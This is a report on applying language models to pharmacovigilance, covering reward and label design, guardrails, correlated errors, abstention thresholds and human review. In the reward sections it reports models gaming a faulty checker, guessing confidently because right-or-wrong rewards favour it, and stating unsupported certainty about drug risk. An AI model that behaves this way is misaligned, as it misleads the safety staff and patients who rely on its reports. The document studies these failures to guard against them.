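Researchers have found partial remedies. Adjali and colleagues varied the list of irrelevant event types in the prompt from one answer to the next, so that the eight answers differed more. Without this variation, F1 on PHEE fell from 60.4% to 50.7%. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) concentrated training on cases where a model's eight answers disagreed or were all wrong. When all eight earned the same reward, below the maximum, the researchers replaced the worst answer with a correct one written in advance, which happened in about 5% of groups. A company could do the same with its own missed cases if someone has found them.

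### Labels that penalise correct answers

Nobody has labelled the 1,000 hidden cases in the running example as serious. If a vendor uses the company's old case files as the reference, the rewards for an e-mail describing one of these cases are reversed. The two answers that notice the overnight stay receive 0, and the six that miss it receive 1. The two correct answers then have an advantage of −1.73, so training pushes the model away from them.

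The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review use a simple measure of how informative a checker is:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. In theory, a lower positive value slows learning, a value of 0 causes the model to drift without improving, and a negative value makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises developers to estimate *J* early, because more computing power can't fix training with a *J* of 0 or below.

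For a yes-or-no question such as seriousness, a wrong label both rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one, so if a share *m* of the labels is wrong, *J* is 1 − 2*m*. Over all 50,000 reports, 2% of the labels are wrong and *J* is 0.96. But if annotators missed 70% of the hospital stays that people describe indirectly, *J* for those messages is −0.4. Applying *J* to a subgroup in this way is an inference, and correct labels on plainly worded cases might offset some of the damage. Still, good label quality overall does not prevent errors on unusual phrases.

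Experiments that trained models on math problems support the distinction between scattered and repeated errors. A small model scored 72.0% on a standard test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Wrong rewards hurt other models more, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes lowered the score steadily more as their share grew, from 1.5 points at 10% of the labels to 9.8 points at 100%. A statistical correction failed on such labels even when the researchers used the true error rates. Annotators who overlook the same phrases as the model would produce such labels.

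Companies may want to have another program write the labels. Yu and colleagues used an established radiology labeller to train their models. On reports from the hospital data used in training, their best model scored lower than the labeller, with an F1 of 84.2% against 88.1%. On reports from another institution, it scored slightly higher, with 84.6% against 82.6%. A trained model can therefore slightly outperform the program that labelled its training data, but this is weak evidence that it would find a kind of event that the program always misses.

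Coding has a different labelling problem, because a strict check would reject acceptable alternatives, such as *Hypertension* when the reference term is *Blood pressure increased*. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected over language, format or notation. A check that accepts any term from the right system organ class is too loose, because it would pass *Palpitations* when the reference term is *Cardiac arrest*.

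Wrongly accepted answers tend to do more damage than wrongly rejected ones, especially if the model can produce them reliably. In one arithmetic experiment, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A model that assigns MedDRA terms could similarly learn to give one common term if it earned full credit for any heart-related term, though nobody seems to have tested this.

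Training can remove rare terms from a model's output even if every label is right. Suppose coders record "she had a funny turn" as *Dizziness* nine times in ten and as *Seizure* once, when the rest of the message describes jerking limbs. A model that always answers *Dizziness* averages 0.9 points per message, while one that answers *Seizure* at random one time in ten averages only 0.82. A model that uses the whole message can do better than both, but it has to learn to do so from a small number of cases. *Medical Coding with Biomedical Transformer Ensembles and Zero/Few-shot Learning* (2022) reports about 26,000 preferred terms in MedDRA, so even 100,000 coded phrases would provide fewer than four per term on average, and most of the phrases would be for common terms.

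### Why guessing pays

A right-or-wrong reward gives "I can't tell" the same score as a mistake, so an unsure model does better by guessing, like a student who loses no marks for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

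The remedy they propose is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *c* points for a wrong one. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above 0 only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being correct. With a penalty of 9 points, that threshold rises to 90%.

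A 90% threshold is too low for rare events. In the running example, a model that answers "non-serious" without reading the report is right 98% of the time. With a penalty of 9, it would still earn 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80 points per report, far more than it would by abstaining. Answering blindly scores worse than abstaining only when the penalty exceeds 49. A company whose physicians would read 99 harmless reports to avoid missing one serious case should set the penalty for a wrong "non-serious" at 99, and can keep a much lower penalty for a wrong "serious". If training rescales the scores within each group, the size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions all at once.

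Another approach asks the model to state its confidence and rewards it for being realistic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and confidence lies between 0 and 1. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, but a wrong answer given with 30% confidence loses only 0.09. They proved that the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

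The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Ordinary right-or-wrong training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). On unfamiliar kinds of questions, ordinary training widened the gap from the untrained model's 40 points to 46, while the new reward reduced it to 21.

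These are large improvements, but none of the questions concerned drug safety, and a model with a small average gap can still miss every rare case. For example, a model that calls each of the 50,000 reports non-serious with 98% confidence has no gap. The company would also need to check whether the model is less confident about the reports it gets wrong.

Models can also misreport uncertainty in the source text. When a doctor writes "possible drug reaction", the model should record the doubt and be fully confident that the doctor expressed it. Yu and colleagues used a reward that checked whether each finding was present, absent or uncertain. Even so, on the reports from the other institution, their best model gave the right status and supporting evidence for only 12.5% of the uncertain findings, compared with 81% of those that were present. Rewarding the right status was evidently not enough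 to teach it, at least when the labels came from an automatic program. In a case report, the same weakness could lead a model to record a daughter's question about whether the tablets caused the reaction as a statement that they did.

### The liver injury audit

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, tested how recent models behave when they lack evidence about a drug. In June 2026 they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-35B, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to rate the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. Each model answered three times from memory and three times with a packet of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical literature. When the researchers supplied the packet, they told the model to use only those abstracts and to abstain if they contained no direct evidence of liver injury.

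The packets for 38 of the drugs held no direct evidence. When answering about these drugs from memory, the models abstained between 5.3% (Qwen) and 33.3% (GPT-5.5) of the time. With the packets, all five abstained every time. This shows that the models follow a clear instruction, but it is poor evidence that they notice missing evidence by themselves, because the prompt stated how many direct records the packet contained. In a further test on two of the models, urging more caution when they answered from memory raised abstention but didn't eliminate the low-risk answers.

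Answering from memory can be reasonable, since a model may have learned reliable facts about an old drug. The more worrying answers rated a drug as low-risk, with high stated confidence, even though reference lists link it to liver injury. All five models gave such answers from memory, but with the packets only one model did, and only once.

Two experts reviewed a selection of the answers and found fewer problems than the reference lists would suggest. One judged all 24 of the low-risk ratings they examined clinically reasonable. The other objected to three. One answer gave aliskiren, a blood pressure drug, a risk score of zero with high confidence, which was too certain even though a low rating was defensible. The other two rated bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, as low-risk despite rare reports of liver injury. Counting disagreements with a reference list therefore overstates the number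 of clinical errors, though the disagreements did lead the reviewers to some real ones.

The packets also had gaps. A later PubMed search found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the original packets had covered only nine of the 14 drugs with such evidence in titles and abstracts. A model that abstains because its packet is empty has followed its instructions, but a reader would be wrong to take the abstention to mean that the drug is safe. Qwen was also too cautious when the packet did contain direct evidence, giving a definite risk level in only 26% of its answers, compared with 89% to 100% for the other models.

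The audit measured unsupported certainty in a drug safety task, which few studies have done. It did not compare training methods, so it can't show that right-or-wrong rewards caused the behaviour, although the pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation. The models also judged drugs in general and might behave differently when reading one patient's report.

### What better rewards and labels have achieved

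Khosravi and colleagues ran the closest available test of a reward that penalises dangerous misses most heavily. Their models took a patient's profile and a prescription as input, classified the prescription as safe or unsafe, and listed the risks. The cases were synthetic, and none of the 11 test drugs appeared in training. The table compares five of the 12 models before and after reward-based training.

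| Model | Unsafe prescriptions found, before and after | False alarms on safe prescriptions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% → 95.5% | 24.6% → 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% → 97.4% | 16.0% → 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% → 98.7% | 20.3% → 27.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% → 98.4% | 15.4% → 40.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 98.8% | 3.7% → 12.8% |

Recall rose in ten of the 12 models, but false alarms rose in seven. For Qwen3-4B, recall fell even though missed unsafe cases carried the largest penalty. The same penalties can evidently raise recall in one model and lower it in another, so a company has to test the result on its own model. If the model in the running example changed as much as ShieldGemma did, it would find 31 more serious cases a year and raise about 12,000 more false alarms, roughly 390 for each extra case.

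The training stage helped most with risks that require several steps of reasoning, such as an allergy to a related drug. For allergies and adverse reactions, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 43.7% to 68.7%. But the penalty for unnecessary flags discouraged the models from naming rare risks, such as those related to body weight, so measured performance improved overall while falling on the rarest risks. The size of that drop is uncertain because Khosravi and colleagues had only 12 test cases for body weight and eight for tobacco.

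Longer texts need a different kind of reward. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a method that splits a clinical note into single facts, checks them against the conversation between doctor and patient, and uses the F1 score as the reward. The method could be adapted to safety narratives, where it would penalise invented and omitted facts. But a narrative that omits only the overnight stay from 20 required facts still has an F1 of 0.97, the same as one that omits only the lot number. Giving the stay more weight should help even if training rescales the rewards within each group, because the weight changes which of the eight narratives scores highest. Applying the method to safety narratives is an inference.

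Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model marks as met or unmet. Gupta and Joshi report a study of medical rubrics in which a weak judge at first wrongly credited 10.3% of the unmet criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even with the strong judge, though, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% of the prompts. A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important criteria, as a rubric for narratives would if it omitted hospital stays.

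Better labels have a more direct effect. In mathematics, researchers had a small second model recheck only the answers that the first checker had rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and training time by 6%. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used models from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The approach nevertheless suits drug safety, where a person would reread every report that the model classifies as serious but that was previously labeled non-serious.

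In the running example, rereading the 3,400 flagged reports would take about 570 hours and correct 950 of the 1,000 wrong labels. The other 50 would stay wrong because the model missed those cases too, and further training would reward it for missing them. To find these cases, people have to read reports the model did not flag or use later information, such as a hospital letter.

A reaction that nobody has described has no correct label to train on. If the reference label for an early practolol report had been *Dry eye*, a model would have received full reward for choosing that term. A vendor could include training cases where no existing term fits and reward the model for keeping the reporter's own words. That might make the model less likely to assign a familiar code to an unusual description, but the training cases would still have to come from known reactions.

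## Technical checks around the model

Models still make some errors after training, so companies add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block, correct or redirect its output. A hard guardrail gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether a drug name appears in the source. A soft guardrail gives a score, and the company chooses the score at which a person takes over. The table shows how the main checks apply to drug safety reports.

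| Check | A failure it catches | A failure it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Source link for every field | The record mentions a "first dose" that the message doesn't | No field records the overnight stay |
| Comparison of drug and event names | A drug appears only in the output | The record blames ibuprofen instead of Brenavil, and the e-mail names both |
| Forced referral of designated events | The model marks anaphylaxis as non-serious | "Her throat closed up" becomes *Throat irritation* |
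| Lookup in labels and dictionaries | The model invents a MedDRA term | The model picks a real term that doesn't fit |
| Second model | Only one model misreads a phrase | Both models overlook it |
| Uncertainty score | The model is wrong and unsure | The model is wrong and confident |

### Links from each field to the message

Source links require the model to quote the passage it relied on for each field. A program can then confirm that the passage appears word for word in the message and reject any field without a matching passage. The system that Ma and colleagues tested on Chinese hospital notes stored each event with its original sentence.

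A genuine passage can still fail to support the field it is cited for. Shi and colleagues warn that an answer may cite valid records while overstating indirect evidence. For example, "Could it be the tablets?" is a real quotation, but it doesn't justify entering "caused by Brenavil". Somebody has to judge whether the passage supports the field, which is harder to automate than matching text.

Checking the links from completed fields back to the message exposes invented facts but not omitted ones, because an omitted fact has no field and therefore no link to check. In the summary that left out the overnight stay, every remaining statement would still have a correct link. The value "non-serious" is also hard to link, because it depends on the whole message containing no seriousness criterion.

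A company could run the check in the other direction and highlight everything in the message that no field cites. The links would have to point to phrases rather than whole sentences. Helen Marsh wrote "They did a heart tracing and she was kept in overnight", and if a record cited the whole sentence for the tracing, the overnight stay would not be highlighted. Phrase-level links would leave the stay highlighted, along with harmless text such as her question about halving the tablet. The highlighting would need testing, since reviewers may learn to ignore it if most of the highlighted text is harmless.

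### GSK's checks on translated reports

The most detailed guardrail study in drug safety is *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), by Hakim, Painter and colleagues at GSK and Harvard. They built three guardrails around a model that turns Japanese case reports into English narratives. *Scientific Reports* published a version in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint. The team fine-tuned three open models on about 131,000 past reports in four languages, plus general translation examples, and chose mT5-XL, which predicted the reference translations best.

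Experts checked the model's translations of 210 reports against human translations and judged only 35% clinically accurate. Serious cases had priority when the reports were chosen. The results table shows that 60% of the translations contained a wrong drug name or other incorrect drug information, and 71% had a wrong or missing adverse event or a wrong outcome, though the article's text gives slightly lower rates. Current models would probably translate much better, but these translations contained many errors for the guardrails to detect.

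The name check targets what Hakim and colleagues call a "never event", an error so dangerous and preventable that it should never happen. The software searches both texts for terms from GSK's drug dictionary and from MedDRA, treating a brand name and its generic name as the same drug. It flags any name that appears in only one text, so it can find lost names as well as invented ones. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the reviewers had identified as invented. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the check catches more than 86% of such cases.

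The check missed a misspelled drug name if the translation spelled it correctly elsewhere. Event names were harder to match than drug names, and many event terms had no match even in the human translations. An enquiries desk would have even more trouble matching events. "Her heart was pounding" doesn't contain the word *Palpitations*, so the correct code would set off a false alarm unless the company added everyday synonyms. Comparing names also doesn't show which drug the reporter suspected or whether a negation was lost.

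A separate document-level check is meant to stop text that isn't a case report from reaching the model. It converts each document into a list of numbers representing its content, then measures the distance to the most similar past reports. The researchers tested it on 80 genuine reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. A randomly chosen outside document was farther from past reports than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time.

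That is too weak for a filter that discards documents, although Hakim and colleagues suggest either discarding or flagging them. Helen Marsh's e-mail begins as a dosage question and doesn't look much like a case report. The first account of a new reaction, such as the one practolol caused, might look even more unusual. An intake system should use this score only to send unusual documents to a person.

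### Fixed lists and reference sources

Some reports should reach a person regardless of the model's output. A simple program can refer every report that mentions an event on the company's list of serious events. The company could base its list on the designated medical events that EMA publishes for its own signal detection. The program should search the reporter's words as well as the assigned codes, so that a coding error does not also defeat this check.

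In the earlier example, the model missed 15 of 100 designated serious events. If, hypothetically, nine of those 15 reports contained a listed term or an everyday synonym, the rule would reduce the misses to six, but the requirement allows only one. The rule would also refer messages containing "no sign of anaphylaxis" to a person, who could dismiss them quickly.

Retrieval gives the model a current label or dictionary, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* reports that GPT-4o without retrieval gave the epilepsy drug phenytoin a likelihood score of D for liver injury. With access to LiverTox, a reference source, it gave the correct score of A, which means a well-known cause. Kim and colleagues cite a system in which retrieval raised the accuracy of data lookups from 8.3% to 78.3%, which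 still left more than a fifth of them wrong.

The search can fail. In Ma and colleagues' system, the five retrieved cases included the relevant labelled one about 91% of the time. To assess expectedness, a program should select the label by product, country and date, because a similarity search might return an old version. Retrieval also depends on what the model has extracted from the report. If it misses the palpitations, nothing will trigger a check of whether the Brenavil label lists them.

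### Why a second model may miss the same case

A second model can answer the same question independently, and the company can refer any report on which the two disagree. But when both make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for how often that happens:

share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

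Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The researchers tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies these values to the 1,000 hidden serious cases, of which the vendor's model misses 50. The counts are illustrative, because correlations for drug safety reports may differ.

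| Second model | Misses on its own | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 50 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Different family | 50 | 0.26 | 15 |
| Same family | 50 | 0.36 | 20 |
| Different family, less accurate | 100 | 0.26 | 22 |

A less accurate second model can therefore cancel the benefit of choosing a different family. In the experiments, that benefit was small and inconsistent. With one method, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

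Errors overlap partly because developers train their models on much of the same public text. If that text usually describes a hospital stay with words such as "admitted", two models may both be more likely to miss "kept in overnight" in a question about tablets. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that their errors are independent.

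Adding more models doesn't remove the problem, because they can all fail on the same cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. If a company flags a report whenever any of its models does, it misses only the cases that every model misses. It should count those cases directly on a labelled test set rather than estimate them from pairwise correlations. A plain word search may help more than a third language model, because its errors have different causes.

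Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "the patient stayed in hospital overnight" and "the patient did not stay in hospital overnight". A model that accepts both has made an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't detect the error if both models have overlooked the stay and consistently deny it.

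### Choosing an abstention threshold

Abstention means that the system passes a case to a person instead of answering. This requires a score that is higher when the model is wrong. The model's stated confidence is a poor choice because training can reward confident guesses. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, all the models stated more than 80% confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. The probabilities they assigned to their chosen answers better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

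Hakim and colleagues tried a similar measure on their translations. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The entropy is 0.19 bits if one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, and 1 bit if each has 50%. The software highlighted the most uncertain tokens for reviewers, and the researchers averaged the entropy over each report. Clinically accurate translations tended to have higher average entropy than inaccurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong. Selecting the reports with the highest average entropy for review would therefore tend to send reviewers the better translations.

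The two results may differ because an exam answer is a single letter, while a narrative can express the same fact in many ways. High entropy in a narrative may therefore reflect a choice of wording instead of doubt about the facts. An omitted sentence also has no tokens to score. It seems better to score the answer to a closed question, such as "Does this message meet a seriousness criterion?"

Suppose the vendor's model provides such a score for the 46,600 reports it didn't flag, 50 of which describe hidden serious events. Suppose also that the company sends the most uncertain of these reports to people who recognise every serious case. The numbers of remaining misses in this table are invented.

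| Share referred | Reports referred | Serious cases still missed | Overall recall | Harmless reports read per extra serious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 95.0% | n/a |
| 5% | 2,330 | 30 | 97.0% | 116 |
| 10% | 4,660 | 22 | 97.8% | 290 |
| 20% | 9,320 | 14 | 98.6% | 582 |
| 40% | 18,640 | 8 | 99.2% | 1,552 |
| 100% | 46,600 | 0 | 100% | 3,494 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. If the safety physicians would read 300 harmless reports to find one additional serious case, the company should refer 10% of reports. If it requires 99% recall, it has to refer 40%, and reading those takes about 3,100 hours a year at ten minutes each. When the two percentages conflict, the company needs a better model, more staff or a different requirement.

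The table also shows whether the score is useful. Referring a random 20% of the reports would leave about 40 serious cases undiscovered, so a score that leaves 14 is informative. A score that leaves more than 40 is worse than random referral, like the average in the GSK study. A vendor might instead say that referring 20% cuts the error rate among the remaining reports from 0.11% to 0.04%. Both rates sound negligible, so a buyer should ask for the number of missed cases.

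The share of cases a model refers to experts is not enough to judge its reliability. *CLIN-LLM*, a diagnosis system, referred about 18% of cases using a threshold set on validation data, but that percentage doesn't show how many errors remained among the other 82%. A company should count the errors among unreferred cases separately for each priority group, using cases that played no part in setting the threshold. Small counts are uncertain estimates of the long-run rate. For example, eight misses in one year are compatible with a long-run average of about three to 16 a year.

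### Errors that remain under rule-based supervision

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, measured what gets past a whole set of checks. The models gave clinical advice and did not process safety reports. Their outputs had to satisfy 15 fixed rules, grouped into five gates:

- valid format
- limits on what the model may recommend
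- handling of missing or uncertain information
- correct use of tools, including a match between patient identifiers
- consistent behaviour when the facts of a case change

If an output broke a rule, the software usually asked the model to repair it, up to twice. It blocked or escalated any output the model couldn't fix. The table shows the share of outputs that broke a rule in 200 synthetic scenarios. With a handoff, a message telling the user to consult a clinician replaced each blocked or escalated output. Without a handoff, the researchers scored the original output.

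| Model | No checks | Checks with handoff | Checks without handoff | Outputs allowed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% |

Qwen's 3% looks safe only because the checks stopped nearly four in five of its outputs. At that rate, a company with 50,000 reports a year would have to handle about 39,000 by hand. Qwen's output was often malformed, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded. Gemma and Sonnet usually produced the right format, so the software could identify which rule an output had broken and include it in the feedback to the model. No clinician handled the escalated cases in this experiment, so the handoff figures exclude any errors a person would have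 made.

In a larger test, Llama 3.1 70B answered 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospital sites. With the handoff, no delivered output broke a rule. An emergency physician reviewed 50 of the final outputs without knowing which had passed the checks. Of the 30 that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at the catastrophic level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The ratings came from one reviewer, and with only 30 outputs, the 95% interval for the harmful share is 7% to 34%.

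A model with a violation rate of 0% can still give harmful advice, because the rate counts only breaches of the rules that the gates enforce. On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 cases written by physicians, Llama 3.1 8B also reached 0% under supervision, yet its answers scored no higher than 0.07 out of 1 for quality. Similarly, a case report could have a valid format, real MedDRA codes, matching drug names and a source for every field, but still omit the overnight stay. A vendor that reports zero violations should also have experts check a sample of the passing outputs against the original messages.

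## Designing human review of individual cases

Wu and colleagues did not learn that their automatic checks had passed harmful outputs until a physician read a sample of the outputs. Most companies also plan to have a person look at the model's work, which vendors often call a "human in the loop". The term does not specify how much of each message the person reads, whether they see the model's answer first, or how many of its errors they catch. A case handler who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day fits the term but may add almost nothing to the model's recall.

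### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS takes three terms for human oversight from the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people help to design the system and monitor its operation, but don't handle each case. With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity and wider effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

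One company can have people in the loop, on the loop and in command. A case handler who approves each seriousness decision on a Brenavil report is in the loop. A quality team that checks a sample of the model's decisions every week is on the loop. The head of drug safety, who bars the model from classifying reports on new products, is in command.

CIOMS acknowledges that sources make these distinctions differently. In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Norén finds it hard to see what "on the loop" would mean in drug safety. In a self-driving car, the person on the loop watches the road and can take the wheel. Someone supervising an inbox can't see an error coming, because an e-mail misfiled as a dosage question looks like any other dosage question until somebody opens it. Periodic audits can reveal such errors later,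 but usually only a person in the loop can correct a case before its deadline.

### What a reviewer adds to the model's recall

Let *R* be the model's recall and *h* the share of the model's misses that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer keeps everything the model found, the two together miss only the cases that both overlook:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − *R*)(1 − *h*)

In the running example, the model has 95% recall, so it misses 50 of the 1,000 hidden serious cases. If reviewers catch 80% of those misses (*h* = 80%), ten cases remain undiscovered and combined recall is 99%. If *h* is 50%, 25 remain and combined recall is 97.5%. A reviewer who sees only the flagged reports can't catch any of the misses, so *h* is 0.

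The minimum for deaths is harder to meet. The system in the earlier example missed 12 of 40 deaths, and the requirement allowed no misses. Even with an *h* of 94%, a reviewer would catch all 12 only about half the time.

Reviewers can also reject correct flags. Only 28% of the vendor's flags are correct, so reviewers spend most of their time dismissing false alarms and will sometimes dismiss a real case. If *k* is the share of correct flags that they keep, then

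combined recall = *kR* + *h*(1 − *R*)

If *k* is 98% and *h* is 50%, the reviewers lose 19 of the 950 cases the model found and add 25 that it missed. Combined recall is 95.6%, only slightly higher than the model's 95%.

Norén has seen that in duplicate detection, a simple rule-based program can flag almost every true duplicate along with a huge number of false ones. The people who check them become desensitized and overlook real duplicates, so the team does not have high recall even though the program does.

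People can also fail to use good advice when there are few false alarms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The model is now obsolete, but the trial is a good reason to measure *k* as well as *h*.

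### Why reviewers catch less as the model improves

People, including annotators, tend to miss targets that are rare, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

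Habit explains some of these misses. After a long run of empty images, people press "absent" before they have taken in what they saw, and letting them correct the answer helps. In difficult searches, though, people who can correct their answers still miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich and colleagues, 2008) found that this effect persisted even when a simple visual feature set the target apart. CIOMS cites the paper when it warns that people overlook very rare errors more often than frequent ones. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with 10% and 50% target prevalence in 60 people and concluded that wandering attention is the main cause.

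These experiments used images, and reading an e-mail is a different task, but the targets in case review are much rarer. Serious cases make up 2% of the 50,000 reports in the running example, and only 0.11% of those the model doesn't flag. A reviewer who reads 40 unflagged reports a day would come across a missed serious case about once every 23 working days. If the model's recall rose to 99% with the same specificity, the interval would be about 116 working days.

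Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
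|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If ten correct suggestions produce this much trust, a case handler who has seen thousands of correct seriousness decisions may be even less likely to question the next one.

A better model also lowers *h* because it leaves fewer easy errors for the reviewer to find. Suppose a vendor raises recall from 95% to 98%, and *h* falls from 60% to 20%. The model's misses drop from 50 to 20, but the misses left after review drop only from 20 to 16, rather than to the eight a company would expect if it assumed a constant *h*.

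### Experiments with clinicians and safety staff

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested whether AI training protects physicians from being misled by incorrect AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The gap was 18.3 points for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis.

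This is good evidence that trained physicians remain vulnerable. It can't show that the course was useless, because the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

Correct advice also helps people, so the net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions roughly ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without it.

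*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on finding drug-related errors. Six hospital pharmacists in Singapore reviewed invented patient records with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, in separate rounds at least a day apart. They saw different records in each round. The full set of 40 records contained 91 prescribing errors, and an expert panel rated 29 of them as capable of serious harm.

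The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. The differences between the model, the pharmacists and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although the article presents the result as a clear advantage. Of the errors capable of serious harm, the pharmacists with the model found 66% and the model alone found 52%. The pharmacists found fewer of the inappropriate doses with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues suspect that the model's general training did not include the most current dosing guidance, so its notes may have misled the pharmacists.

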